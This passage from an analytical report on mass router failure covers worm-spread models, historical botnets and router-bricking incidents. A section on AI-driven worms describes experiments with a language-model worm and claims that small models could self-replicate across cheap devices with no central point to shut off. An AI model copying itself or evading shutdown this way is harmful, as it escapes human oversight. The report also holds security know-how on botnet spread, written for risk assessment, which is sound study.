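Owners may also restart an infected router, which often removes the malware but leaves the flaw. If restarts clear a share g of infected devices each hour, the equation becomes da/dt = K × a × (1 − a) − g × a. The worm dies out if g is larger than K. Otherwise, the infected share settles at 1 − g/K. With K at 2 and g at 0.5, three-quarters of the vulnerable devices would be infected at any time, even if owners kept restarting them. *Targeted Quarantine Strategies Mitigate SIS-model Cyber Epidemics on Complex Networks* (2026) states that traditional models of this kind predict poorly on real networks, where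 some devices have far more connections than others.

### Testing the prediction against Slammer

Staniford and colleagues concluded that a well-prepared worm could infect most vulnerable machines on the internet within a few minutes to an hour. They estimated that it might need only tens of seconds if all its targets were identified in advance. *The top speed of flash worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) later described a simulation in which such a worm infected 95% of a million machines in about half a second.

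The Slammer worm, also known as Sapphire, tested the slower prediction on 25 January 2003. It exploited an N-day vulnerability in Microsoft database software for which a patch had existed for about six months. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. The worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. The doubling time is approximate. The same paper gives an initial rate of seven new infections per machine per minute, which in the logistic equation would mean doubling about every six seconds.

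The equation closely matched Slammer's early growth but not what followed. After about three minutes, the infected machines were sending 55 million probes a second, and many networks had no spare capacity. New copies of the worm had to compete with old ones for bandwidth, and some networks collapsed. The congestion slowed the worm but also caused most of the harm. Slammer had no destructive code, but the congestion and the loss of database servers led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

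Many network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. That relieved the congestion but did not limit the number of infections, because the worm had already reached nearly every machine it could.

Slammer confirmed that a worm can spread faster than people can respond, but most router flaws may not allow that speed. Slammer was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single message that needed no reply. Code Red had to wait for each target to answer, and its infections doubled roughly every 37 minutes. Attacks on a router's settings page also need a two-way exchange, so Code Red is probably the closer comparison for many of them. However, Moore and colleagues argued that other small worms could be made about as fast as Slammer.

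They also pointed out that fast worms put less common products at risk. A worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of 20,000 machines in under an hour, whereas experts had previously thought populations that small were too sparse for a worm to find. Many router models have more than 20,000 units online.

### Worms compared with attacks from a central point

An attacker can also run the whole operation from a few machines. The number of devices reached then grows linearly instead of exponentially, but at a hypothetical 100 devices a second, the attack would still get through a million known addresses in just under three hours. Internet scans are fast, so compiling the addresses would add little time.

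The attacker's connection limits the speed of a central attack from the start. A worm gains capacity with each device it infects, until it uses up the bandwidth of the networks it travels through, as Slammer did. Old home routers with slow processors and uplinks would each add less capacity than the database servers Slammer infected.

Internet providers can stop an attack run from a central source by blocking its addresses, although the attacker may move to others. A worm has no single source, so providers have to filter the traffic itself. This was easy with Slammer because few essential services used the same port. Moore and colleagues warned that blocking a port in common use could do more harm than the worm. Providers might face that trade-off in an attack on routers' web pages, which use a common port. They could more easily block a port that only their own staff use to manage customers'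 equipment.

Slow attacks are the hardest to detect. Staniford and colleagues thought a worm hidden in normal traffic could arguably take over 10 million machines. Scans by a central attacker who hasn't yet exploited any devices look much like the scans that security companies and researchers run across the internet every day.

Worms can also reach devices that a central attacker cannot. Nimda, another 2001 worm, spread extensively behind firewalls because it had several ways of getting in. Once a worm controls a home router, address sharing gives the devices behind it little protection.

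The speed of spread may matter less for a mass failure than these comparisons suggest. An attacker could take over devices gradually, then disable enough of them together to cause a mass failure before anyone responded. Moore and colleagues noted that a more sophisticated version of Slammer might have stopped scanning after ten minutes and lain dormant on 75,000 machines, many of which nobody could have identified. A slower attack would, however, risk discovery for longer and give owners more time to replace or restart their devices.

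### Why losses come together

An exploit that works on one router usually works on others with the same firmware, and it may also work on different brands built with the same chip maker's software development kit. Internet providers concentrate the risk further when they give every customer the same router with the same settings and management system, because almost any serious flaw then affects every unit.

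Shared flaws change the worst case much more than the average. In a simple example, a million devices are divided into equal groups, with the same flaws within each group. An attacker has a 10% chance of having a working exploit for any one group, independently of the others.

| How the million devices are grouped | Average loss | Chance of losing at least 400,000 | Chance of losing all |
|---|---|---|---|
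| One standard router | 100,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Five groups, each built on one chip maker's kit | 100,000 | 8% | 1 in 100,000 |
| One hundred unrelated models | 100,000 | Almost zero | Almost zero |

Variety makes a total loss very unlikely, but a fleet that looks varied may resemble the case in the second row. A buyer could own a hundred models from twenty brands that all depend on five kits. The real risk probably lies between the second and third rows, since brands alter the kits and a flawed component may not be reachable on every model. Emulator tests by Tay and colleagues found sharp differences between brands, which is consistent with clustered losses.

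Dan Geer and other security specialists made the same case about Windows in *CyberInsecurity* (2003). They argued that because most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems, most were vulnerable to the same viruses and worms at the same time. They thought the only remedy was to avoid a monoculture, a population of nearly identical systems.

The analyst Gartenberg replied in Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* that any popular system attracts attackers and that "monoculture has nothing to do with it". Macintosh computers had regularly suffered from viruses in the early 1990s, when Apple's market share was only in double digits. This is a fair point about how often attackers strike, and suggests that switching to a less common router won't keep them away for long. But Geer's argument was about how many machines fail in one attack, and a virus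 that infects only Macintoshes leaves other computers running.

CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Microsoft later decided to scramble code in Windows Vista so that attacks would work less reliably from one computer to the next. This was a way to add some variety without giving up market share. Geer called it "total vindication". A router maker could do the same in new firmware, but that would not help models that no longer receive updates.

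Variety also makes more work for defenders, who have to track and fix more products, and it protects devices only while exploits are scarce. If the attacker's chance of having an exploit rose from 10% to 60% for every group in the example, the average loss would be 600,000 devices under all three arrangements. With a hundred unrelated models, a loss of about that size would be nearly certain.

### Worms that use AI

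AI could weaken the protection that variety provides by making it easy to adapt an attack to each device model. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested the University of Toronto worm on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including Linux servers, Windows systems and connected devices. The worm runs a language model on captured computers that have powerful graphics processors, and copies on weaker devices send their queries to those computers. In 15 runs of seven days each, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network.

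A conventional worm with one exploit would have spread only to machines with the flaw it exploited. But every machine in the test had at least one planted flaw, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. The 61.8% figure therefore measures how well the worm adapts and is a poor guide to how far it would spread in a defended network.

The worm was also slow, gaining about three machines a day. Its numbers grew linearly at first, rather than exponentially as in the logistic equation, probably because all copies shared a fixed pool of processors in these runs, so a new copy added no computing power. In separate tests with real processors attached, the worm set up its language model on a captured machine in 68.8% of attempts. A worm that did this repeatedly might accelerate, but Guan and colleagues acknowledge that one starting with a single suitable machine could spread more slowly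 than theirs.

Smaller language models might remove the need for such machines. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, reported experiments at Anthropic on cheap connected devices such as television boxes. They think small models may be months away from copying themselves across these devices, with a doubling time of days and no central point to shut off. At one doubling every three days, growing from one device to a million would take about 60 days, compared with less than three minutes at Slammer's initial pace.

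Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the experiments were simplified and do not show self-replication, and that the controlling model ran elsewhere. Zhou and Freeman themselves say that models with up to 30 billion parameters still make mistakes when completing all the steps in sequence.

The size of AI models also makes them hard to spread. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* note that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious. Even a small model takes up several gigabytes, more than an old home router can hold in memory. Such a router could pass along an AI-driven worm, but another machine would have to run the model. Model size doesn't limit an attacker who uses AI to prepare ordinary exploits in advance, because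 the model doesn't have to spread with them.

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) uses a different kind of model to study what happens when AI speeds up the discovery of flaws and repairs can't keep up. It simulates a company with 260 connected systems, where unrepaired flaws make it easier for an attack to pass from one system to the next. When discovery ran at eight times the normal rate on a network with a few highly connected hubs, the measure of how far an attack spread was 0.84. Doubling repair capacity cut it to 0.59, while weakening the links between systems by 60% cut it only to 0.79. Doing both cut it to 0.55.

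These results contradict the paper's own abstract, which suggests that dividing such networks can work better than faster repair. They are also discouraging for devices past end of life, which can't be repaired faster. But the network was invented, and Faghani had no real data for setting the parameter that links unrepaired flaws to spread, so the ranking of remedies could easily be different for home routers.

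### The worst-case damage estimate

In 2004 Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson estimated that the worst plausible worm attack on the United States would cause about $50 billion in damage, or roughly $1,000 per disabled PC, according to *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (Bekker, 2004). They assumed the worm would attack widely used Windows services, carry destructive code and disable some 50 million PCs, and they counted direct costs such as repairs and lost work.

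The estimate gives the cost of an attack if someone launches it, but not the probability that anyone will. Models of spread do not give that probability either, and better measurements of speed would not provide it. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, by Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, argues that understanding the threat requires knowing which attackers might use a worm, as well as how it spreads and what it carries. Slammer's author could have damaged 75,000 machines but included no code to do so, a choice the logistic equation could not have predicted.

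Writing on a mailing list for network operators, Sean Donelan doubted the size of the estimate because some people already rebuild their Windows computers a few times a year, so companies may have budgeted for much of the cost (Donelan 2004, *Worst cast worm damage estimates*). This objection applies less well to routers, because few households keep a spare or know how to reinstall firmware.

The $1,000-per-device figure doesn't apply to routers either. A home router costs much less than a PC, but its failure cuts off the connection its owner would use to order another. Weaver and Paxson worried that suppliers would not have enough spare PCs after a mass failure. If a million identical routers were bricked in a week, the number of replacements in stock would probably matter more than their price.

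## Botnets built from known flaws

Attackers have been taking over routers and cameras by the hundreds of thousands for more than a decade, mostly before AI could have helped them. Records of these botnets are the best evidence of how well conventional automation lets attackers reach, identify and break into devices, and they also show what operators did with the devices afterward.

### Default passwords: Carna and Mirai

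The Carna botnet began as a joke about trying an obvious default login on random internet addresses, according to *Internet Census 2012*, a paper by its anonymous author. A sample of about 100,000 addresses implied that at least 100,000 devices would accept such a login. The paper calculates that one device trying ten addresses a second would find another within an hour. If each captured device joined the search, their number would double every hour and reach 100,000 in about 16.5 hours. These figures correspond to a K of 1 in the logistic equation for worms, where K is the number of devices each infected device captures per hour early in the spread.

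The first full scan took roughly one night, and the author stopped the automatic spread at about 30,000 devices. From March to December 2012 the botnet grew to about 420,000 devices, all with empty or default passwords, and the author used it to map the whole IPv4 internet. These were about a quarter of the unprotected devices it found, which implies a total near 1.7 million. Many of the others were too small or too limited to run the program.

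The author took care not to disturb the devices. The program ran at the lowest priority, disappeared when a device restarted, and avoided rare types of equipment in case they controlled something important. According to SecurityWeek, the author claimed to have shut the botnet down after the scan. Preparing the botnet took six months and included building versions of the program for nine kinds of processor. AI coding tools could probably make that work much faster today.

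Mirai used the same weakness four years later for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many devices flood a target with traffic to knock it offline. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked its growth with a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million monitored internet addresses. Mirai scanned addresses at random, so its probes regularly reached the telescope, and a quirk in the way Mirai built the probes distinguished them from other scans.

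Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016, after a two-hour preparatory scan from a single address. Within a minute, 834 devices were scanning for new victims. The botnet had infected 11,000 devices after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours. Antonakakis and colleagues put the initial doubling time at 75 minutes, about half the speed of Code Red. Growth must have slowed after that, because at the initial rate the botnet would have gone from 11,000 devices to 64,500 in a little over three hours.

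The devices Mirai infected were poorly suited to spreading it. Most scanned at less than 250 bytes a second, whereas machines infected with Slammer had scanned about 6,000 times faster. Guessing passwords also took time, because Mirai tried ten logins per device, picked at random from a list of 62. The researchers thought either factor, or a bottleneck in the server that installed the malware, could explain Mirai's slow start.

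By September the Mirai botnet had settled at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. One attack that month, on the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs, exceeded 600 gigabits per second. Mirai's creators released its code at the end of September, and rival operators soon ran their own versions, with 33 separate groups of control servers. By late February 2017 only about 100,000 devices remained infected. Infections had fallen by 98.5% at one Colombian provider and by 90.2% at a Vietnamese one, which suggests that some providers had acted to remove the malware.

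The Carna and original Mirai botnets are strong evidence that automation can reach huge numbers of devices, but much weaker evidence about attacks on known flaws, because both spread by logging in to devices.

### From passwords to software flaws

One operator roughly doubled the Mirai botnet, to its peak of 600,000 devices, by adding a single exploit for a software flaw. From 26 November 2016, the new version attacked the service that internet providers use to manage customers' routers, and it caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom. The new infections were concentrated in Europe and had mostly gone by 10 December, probably because providers patched quickly.

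The Reaper botnet, which researchers reported in October 2017, spread through nine software flaws that F5, a network security company, described as fairly rudimentary. Early reports put its size at more than a million organisations, as KrebsOnSecurity (2017) recounted. Netscout's *Reaper Madness* estimated that it fluctuated between only 10,000 and 20,000 devices and was probably meant for paid DDoS attacks within China.

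However, Reaper's scanners had listed another two million devices as candidates without taking them over. Netscout suggested that the scanner might have misidentified them, that the exploit delivery system couldn't handle the volume, or that the operators were holding back. F5 favoured the last explanation and estimated that exploiting a few dozen more public flaws would have added 2.75 million devices. Better AI could help an attacker identify devices correctly and deliver exploits at scale, but it would make little difference if the operators wanted a small botnet.

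Satori, a Mirai descendant that appeared in late 2017, grew much faster. It carried exploits for an apparent zero-day in a home router and for a flaw with a CVE record from 2014. *The brief awakening of the Satori botnet* (Kaspersky ICS CERT, 2017) reports that it grew by more than 280,000 devices in the first 12 hours of monitoring. Dale Drew, chief security strategist at the network operator CenturyLink, told eWeek that it reached 700,000 devices in less than four days, mostly in Egypt and Latin America, where the affected routers were common.

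Drew thought the routers' similarity contributed to the growth. He said one exploit works across a maker's whole range, whereas Windows users customise their computers in ways that hinder attackers. He considered routers a worse monoculture than the Windows computers Dan Geer had warned about.

Check Point's *Huawei Routers Exploited to Create New Botnet* (2017) identified the suspected operator of Satori as an amateur, and the botnet reused much of Mirai's code. The group behind Satori and several related botnets mainly looked for weak passwords and started exploiting new flaws as they became known, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2020). The group's main business was selling access to its botnets, prosecutors wrote in the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska's *Washington Man Sentenced for Role in Developing “Mirai” Successor Botnets* (2020). A judge sentenced one member, aged 22, to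 13 months in prison.

It isn't clear who stopped Satori. Drew credited security researchers and two large internet providers, who blocked its control server and began patching routers. But the Chinese security company 360 Netlab saw the server send the infected devices a command to stop scanning, so the operator may have given up after researchers published their findings.

### Networks run for states

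VPNFilter came closest to the mass-failure scenario because it controlled hundreds of thousands of devices and had a function for disabling them. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, disclosed it in May 2018 and estimated that it had infected at least 500,000 routers and storage devices in at least 54 countries. It had been growing quietly since at least 2016. Shadowserver's *VPNFilter* (2018) attributes it to a group allegedly linked to Russian military intelligence.

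The malware could steal website passwords, watch for industrial control traffic and hide the origin of other attacks. Some versions could also make a device unusable, and the operators could trigger this on one device or many at once. Talos had high confidence that the operators could do this to most of the devices they controlled, and warned that most owners would be unable to repair the damage.

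Infections in Ukraine rose sharply on 8 May and again on 17 May. Talos feared an imminent attack there and published before it had finished its research. On the day Talos published, US authorities announced a court-backed operation against the botnet. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Actions to Disrupt Advanced Persistent Threat 28 Botnet* describes the botnet as hundreds of thousands of devices. Talos reported no mass use of the disabling function.

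VPNFilter is therefore good evidence that a capable attacker can meet the first three conditions on half a million devices and prepare for the fourth, the choice to disable them. The claim that most of them could have been disabled rests on expert judgement, and no attack tested it. Talos had no definitive proof of how the attackers got in, but it concluded that they had needed no zero-days because every affected model it had identified had well-known public flaws.

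Later state-linked networks were mostly smaller and served to hide hackers' activity. In December 2023, Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network operator Lumen, exposed the KV botnet, thousands of old routers and firewalls that the Chinese state-backed hacking group Volt Typhoon used to spy on American infrastructure. A US operation then removed the malware from hundreds of routers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, KV had hidden Volt Typhoon's activity while the group targeted communications, energy, transport and water systems. The main part of the botnet was largely defunct by early 2024.

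Raptor Train was much larger, with more than 200,000 routers, cameras, video recorders and other consumer devices when US authorities disrupted it in 2024. The US Department of Justice attributed it to state-sponsored hackers working for Integrity Technology Group, a company in Beijing. The operators tried to prevent the FBI's disruption but failed.

### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

Published investigations of the following botnets describe ordinary automation. By 2025, however, attackers could have used AI to write or adapt exploits, and an outsider might not have been able to tell.

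The biggest botnets were Aisuru and Kimwolf. American, Canadian and German authorities acted against them and two others, JackSkid and Mossad, in March 2026. The four had infected more than three million devices in total, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, roughly 50 times the size of Mirai's attack on Krebs. The operators sold access to other criminals, some of whom demanded payments from their victims.

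Two of the four, Kimwolf and JackSkid, allegedly infected devices that a firewall would normally shield from the internet. This matters for the first condition, exposure, because counts of exposed devices omit them. The department gave three million as a total for all four botnets and did not divide it between exposed and shielded devices.

The RondoDox botnet shows that an attacker can break into devices without first identifying them. It sends many exploits to an address and sees whether one works, a method Trend Micro calls an "exploit shotgun". Trend Micro first detected RondoDox in June 2025, when it was using a flaw that researchers had demonstrated at a hacking contest two and a half years earlier. By that autumn it carried exploits for 56 flaws in equipment from more than 30 makers.

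Trying every exploit on every device is practical. If an attacker can make 1,000 attempts a second against a million reachable devices, trying all 56 exploits on each would take about 15.6 hours, while trying only the right one would take about 17 minutes. Perfect identification would save about 15 hours, which matters in a race against defenders but makes little difference to a criminal building a botnet over months. However, trying every exploit is easier to detect, and some of the wrong ones may crash devices.

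Of the 56 flaws, 18 had no CVE number, a somewhat larger share than Wang and colleagues found for end-of-life devices.

The collection had grown to more than 80 exploits by the time of *The Industrialization of Botnets*, a later Trend Micro report by Verma, Patel and Dulude, which found that botnets still used flaws from 2016. The report describes RondoDox as a paid DDoS service that infects hundreds of thousands of devices. Its data cover attack events, which peaked at 671 in October 2025, so they can't confirm the number of infected devices.

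The KadNap botnet is smaller and more selective. Lumen's Black Lotus Labs began tracking it in August 2025 and found an average of about 14,000 infected devices a day, mostly Asus routers, with 60% in the United States. A service called Doppelganger sells them as proxies, which carry a customer's traffic so that it appears to come from someone's home. Doppelganger appears to be a new name for a service that had used routers infected with TheMoon, the malware in the FBI's 2025 warning about end-of-life devices.

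Chris Formosa, a Lumen researcher, told Ars Technica that KadNap infects devices through flaws their owners have left unpatched and is unlikely to use zero-days. According to Ars Technica's *14,000 routers are infected by malware that's highly resistant to takedowns* (2026), so many of the infected routers are Asus models probably because the operators had obtained a reliable exploit for them. Infected devices find their control servers by passing queries to one another, which makes the servers hard to locate and block. Lumen blocked KadNap's traffic on its own network, but other providers would have to do the same on theirs.

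JDY, once part of KV, searches for targets on behalf of Chinese state-backed groups. It survived the action against KV and grew from about 650 devices in January 2024 to more than 1,500 in 2026. Lumen's Black Lotus Labs found that JDY increased its scans of one firewall maker's equipment immediately after a new flaw was disclosed, and that most of the addresses it scanned belonged to the US military and associated organisations. It compares devices' responses with a library of patterns and sends the results to a central server. The malware does not attack the targets itself, but Lumen believes that other groups use the results to do so, often within hours of a flaw's disclosure.

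JDY fingerprints chosen targets with fixed rules and RondoDox skips fingerprinting altogether. Both methods work well enough for their operators without a language model.

### How reliable the sizes are

| Botnet | Period | Estimated size | Way in | Purpose | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carna | 2012 | 420,000 | Empty or default passwords | Mapping the internet | Author claimed to have shut it down |
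| Mirai | From 2016 | 600,000 at its peak | Default passwords, later also software flaws | DDoS attacks | Fell to 100,000 by February 2017, but variants continued |
| Reaper | 2017 | 10,000–20,000 | Nine software flaws | Probably paid DDoS attacks | Unclear |
| Satori | 2017 | 280,000–700,000 | One N-day and one apparent zero-day | Selling access, DDoS attacks | Scanning stopped in December 2017 |
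| VPNFilter | 2016–18 | At least 500,000 | Probably N-days and default passwords | Spying and cover, with an option to disable | US operation in May 2018 |
| KV | Exposed in 2023 | Thousands | Weaknesses in old routers and firewalls | Cover for spying | Largely defunct by early 2024 |
| Raptor Train | Disrupted in 2024 | More than 200,000 | Software flaws | State-sponsored hacking | US operation |
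| Aisuru, Kimwolf and two others | Disrupted in 2026 | More than 3 million together | Varied | DDoS attacks, selling access | Joint operation in March 2026 |
| RondoDox | From 2025 | No reliable figure | Dozens of flaws, mostly N-days | Paid DDoS attacks | Active in late 2025 |
| KadNap | From 2025 | 14,000 a day | Probably N-days | Selling proxies | Active in March 2026 |
| JDY | Exposed in 2023 | More than 1,500 | Unclear | Finding targets for state hackers | Active in 2026 |

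The sizes in this table are not directly comparable because some are counts of the devices infected at one time, while others include every device infected over months. Because devices change addresses, counting addresses can greatly overstate a botnet's size. The Mirai telescope recorded scans from 55.4 million addresses over seven months, more than 90 times the botnet's peak size. Antonakakis and colleagues avoided this error by counting only devices scanning at the start of each hour, which makes theirs the most reliable of the large figures.

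Most of the other figures come from security companies, which sell protection against the botnets they describe. Their estimates aren't necessarily too high. Netscout, for example, drastically cut the Reaper figure. But outsiders can rarely check the estimates, because the companies don't usually publish the underlying data.

Counts also leave out undiscovered botnets. VPNFilter grew for about two years before anyone exposed it, and a network of 1,500 devices that scans selectively is much harder to notice than one that floods websites. The record therefore overrepresents conspicuous criminal botnets and probably misses some of the state-run networks that matter most to the scenario.

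### What AI would have to improve on

Conventional automation already exploits old flaws on a large scale. By 2018, three unrelated groups had each controlled about half a million devices using default passwords, a few exploits or both, so a botnet of that size built today would not be evidence that AI had helped. The RondoDox botnet uses ten-year-old flaws and dozens of exploits at once, so neither of those would be evidence of AI either.

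AI's contribution would be visible if operators did things that earlier ones found difficult. Each botnet covered a limited range of equipment. Satori relied on two exploits, and even RondoDox's collection is small compared with the number of router and camera models in use. It would be new for an operator to suddenly have working exploits for hundreds of models, including many with no public exploit, or to infect most of the devices on a list like Reaper's two million candidates.

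Speed is a less promising sign, because Satori already gained more than 20,000 devices an hour in its first half-day, and an attacker who prepares for months has little need to go faster. AI could matter more by increasing the number of people able to build such botnets. Yet an amateur with borrowed code built one in 2017, so attacking a few common models already required little skill.

The total sizes of past botnets overstate how many devices attackers have compromised through N-days alone. Carna and Mirai mostly used passwords, Satori apparently used a zero-day, and how VPNFilter infected devices is only inferred. KadNap is a clearer N-day case but has only 14,000 devices. The VPNFilter evidence can reasonably be read as showing that attackers compromised several hundred thousand devices through public flaws alone, but this is less certain than that they compromised as many through passwords.

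### Why operators keep devices working

Nearly all of these operators needed the devices to keep working. The operators of Satori, Aisuru and KadNap earned money from access or traffic, and those of KV and JDY made hostile activity look like ordinary household or office traffic. In a recent case that the U.S. Department of Justice announced, Russian military intelligence used hijacked home routers to collect passwords and emails. This also requires the routers to keep carrying their owners' traffic.

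Botnet operators defend the devices they hijack against rival operators. Mirai removed competing malware and closed the services through which rivals could enter. Carna's author did something similar after finding a hostile botnet called Aidra on some of the same devices. Verma and colleagues describe removing competing malware as standard practice by 2025. An attacker who wanted to disable every vulnerable router would therefore find some already closed by earlier hijackers, at least until those routers restarted.

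These incentives could change. A government might give up its cover at the start of a war. Talos read VPNFilter's disabling function as a sign that its operators would destroy devices to hide their tracks. A criminal who expected arrest would have less to lose. Someone might also buy access instead of hijacking devices themselves, although renting DDoS attacks or proxies doesn't necessarily give a customer enough control to disable the devices.

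Botnet records are also biased because they mostly exclude attackers who wanted destruction from the start. An attacker who disables devices immediately has no botnet for researchers to count. At least one such attacker existed by 2017 and used malware called BrickerBot to try to disable insecure devices.

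## Attacks and accidents that put many devices out of service

The largest well-documented failures of routers and modems each cut off between tens of thousands and about 900,000 customers of a single provider within hours or days. Investigators have not confirmed that attackers deliberately caused any of these failures by exploiting publicly known flaws. The case closest to the feared outcome occurred in 2023, when an attacker permanently disabled hundreds of thousands of routers in the United States, but nobody has publicly established how the attacker got into them.

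### Deutsche Telekom, November 2016

The outage that affected the most customers was a side effect of a failed attempt to hijack routers. Deutsche Telekom's customers in Germany began to lose their connections on Sunday, 27 November 2016. The Star's *German Internet outage was failed botnet attempt* (2016) reports that the outage affected as many as 900,000 of the company's 20 million fixed-line customers, and that the number began to fall sharply on Monday. According to Deutsche Telekom, some of these customers had only restricted service, so fewer than 900,000 routers stopped working completely.

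The attacker used the version of Mirai that targeted providers' router-management service. This service accepts messages from the internet so that the provider can tell a router to check in. Deutsche Telekom's *The "open interface" myth* explains that the method apparently came from a publication earlier that month about a severe flaw in another manufacturer's router, which Deutsche Telekom did not supply. The exploit could not infect Deutsche Telekom's own routers, but it made some models malfunction, cutting off internet access and internet phone service.

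It is less clear why they malfunctioned. The company said the attack had overloaded the routers, but it also blamed a coding error in the exploit, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet. The security firm Comsecuris tested one of the models and found that it did not have the flaw but could hang under even moderate traffic, which fits the overload explanation better. In either case, the outage was caused by the attacker's failed attempts to use the exploit on devices it could not infect.

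Fortune (2016) reported that the company advised customers to unplug their routers for 30 seconds and restart them. This usually worked once the company began filtering the attack traffic out of its network. Without the filter, the same traffic could presumably have disabled a router again. The company also sent new firmware to the affected routers through its remote-management system and expected to take a few more days to reach them all.

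According to DW, Deutsche Telekom estimated the damage at €2 million, or about €2.20 per affected customer. Replacing the routers would have cost far more. The attacker told a German court that a Liberian telecoms company had paid him to use hijacked routers against a local rival. His lawyer called the work "amateurish". The court gave the attacker a 20-month suspended sentence.

The botnet operator in this case needed working routers but disabled a great many by mistake, although most recovered after a restart. An attacker who tries exploits on every device that responds can therefore cause a mass outage without intending to. This weakens the argument that routers are fairly safe from mass failure because botnet operators need them to keep working.

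### BrickerBot and Silex

BrickerBot was malware that deliberately disabled insecure devices. Its author, who used the name the Janit0r, wanted to destroy them before criminals could add them to botnets like Mirai. In December 2017 the Janit0r claimed to have bricked more than 10 million devices in a little over a year. F5 had no data to confirm this, but it had noticed a lull in attacks on connected devices and speculated that BrickerBot or similar malware was responsible.

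Official confirmation is limited. ICS-CERT's *BrickerBot Permanent Denial-of-Service Attack (Update A)* (2017), an alert from the US government team for industrial system security, relied on public reports. According to those reports, BrickerBot got into devices through hard-coded passwords, which manufacturers build into the firmware.

The Janit0r also claimed a part in several known outages, including Deutsche Telekom's. The Janit0r described infecting the company's routers, but Deutsche Telekom said the attack had infected none.

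The size of an outage can be in doubt even when the outage certainly happened. In July 2017 malware hit modems at BSNL, India's state-owned telecoms operator. Its chairman said nearly 2,000 were affected, according to Millennium Post's *BSNL asks Net users to change password after malware attack* (2017). Bose's *Was It "BrickerBot"?* gives a figure of 60,000, plus about 10,000 customers of another operator, MTNL. Both accounts blame unchanged default passwords at BSNL, but neither explains how the modems were counted.

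The most detailed account of what customers went through comes from Sierra Tel, a small provider in California. In April 2017 an attack reset one model of modem so that it could not log in to the network, and thousands of people lost their connections. Staff had to reinstall the software on each modem. Sierra News Online's *No Personal Data Compromised In Sierra Tel Hack* describes people lining up at the company's offices, technicians working around the clock and runners taking new modems to local businesses.

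Sierra Tel used up its stock of 1,500 modems. When it tried to order 2,000 more, the manufacturer offered 100 for the following week. Sierra Tel later expected a delivery of 1,000. It said other providers had also needed replacements and had exhausted the manufacturer's stock. The repairs took nearly two weeks, according to SC Media. The Janit0r said BrickerBot and another kind of malware might have caused the outage, but the cause remains unclear.

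The Silex malware appeared in June 2019, and its author claimed to be a 14-year-old boy in Europe. Larry Cashdollar, a researcher at the internet company Akamai, caught it on a decoy device and reported that it logged in to devices with known default passwords and then disabled them (Cashdollar, 2019, *SIRT Advisory*). Like the Janit0r, Silex's author said he wanted to deprive botnet operators of targets.

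Cashdollar told Threatpost that Silex had bricked 2,000 devices within a few hours and about 4,000 at its peak. The source of these numbers is unclear, because a decoy records only attacks on itself. A researcher quoted by Security Affairs said that an earlier figure of 361 came from the attacker. The later totals may have too. There is better evidence for how the attack ended. The malware's author took the control server offline, and when Cashdollar ran the malware on a spare computer, it stalled while trying to reach that server.

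Owners could have repaired their devices by reinstalling the firmware, but Cashdollar expected most people to assume that a $30 camera had failed on its own and throw it away. Small destructive attacks could therefore easily go unreported.

### The Viasat modems, February 2022

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, an attacker disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on KA-SAT, a network that provides broadband across Europe. According to the *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) by Viasat, the network's owner, the attacker got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff connect to a private network from outside. The attacker then reached the system for managing customers' modems and used its ordinary commands to disable many modems at once.

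At about 03:02 UTC, modems in Ukraine also began flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay connected. The number of modems online fell gradually until about 04:15. Large numbers of modems across much of Europe then dropped off the network within about 45 minutes.

The attack disabled most of the active modems in Ukraine. It affected several thousand customers there and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. It also affected remote control systems for wind turbines outside Ukraine, according to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of routers of a US provider destroyed*. BTW Media reports that Britain, the EU and the United States attributed the attack to Russia.

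Viasat found no physical damage to the modems and said a factory reset could fully restore them. Some were repaired over the satellite link, but the company considered replacement the quickest solution for others. By 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000 modems to distributors. According to DEF CON's *Defending KA-SAT*, a summary of a later talk by the company, staff worked out within 36 hours what had happened to the modems, but further attacks on the network continued for many weeks.

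### The American routers lost in October 2023

Between 25 and 27 October 2023, hundreds of thousands of home and small-office routers at one US internet provider permanently stopped working. Lumen investigated the event and called it Pumpkin Eclipse, but did not name the provider. Press reports identified it as Windstream, which serves just under 1.2 million households, mainly in rural areas.

The widely repeated figure of 600,000 routers is probably too high. It was Lumen's original estimate and included routers from two manufacturers, ActionTec and Sagemcom. In June 2024, after feedback from a business partner, Lumen (2024) changed the number to "hundreds of thousands" and concluded that ActionTec routers were the main ones affected. Other routers had also disappeared from internet scans, but possibly because the provider had taken steps to limit the damage.

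The scan data suggest that the loss was closer to 200,000 routers than to 600,000, if only ActionTec routers failed. Between 27 and 28 October, Lumen counted a drop of about 179,000 in the addresses that identified themselves as ActionTec routers. heise online describes a scan from 24 October that showed 230,000 ActionTec routers among about 1.24 million devices on the network. The loss could have been higher, because scans miss routers that don't respond.

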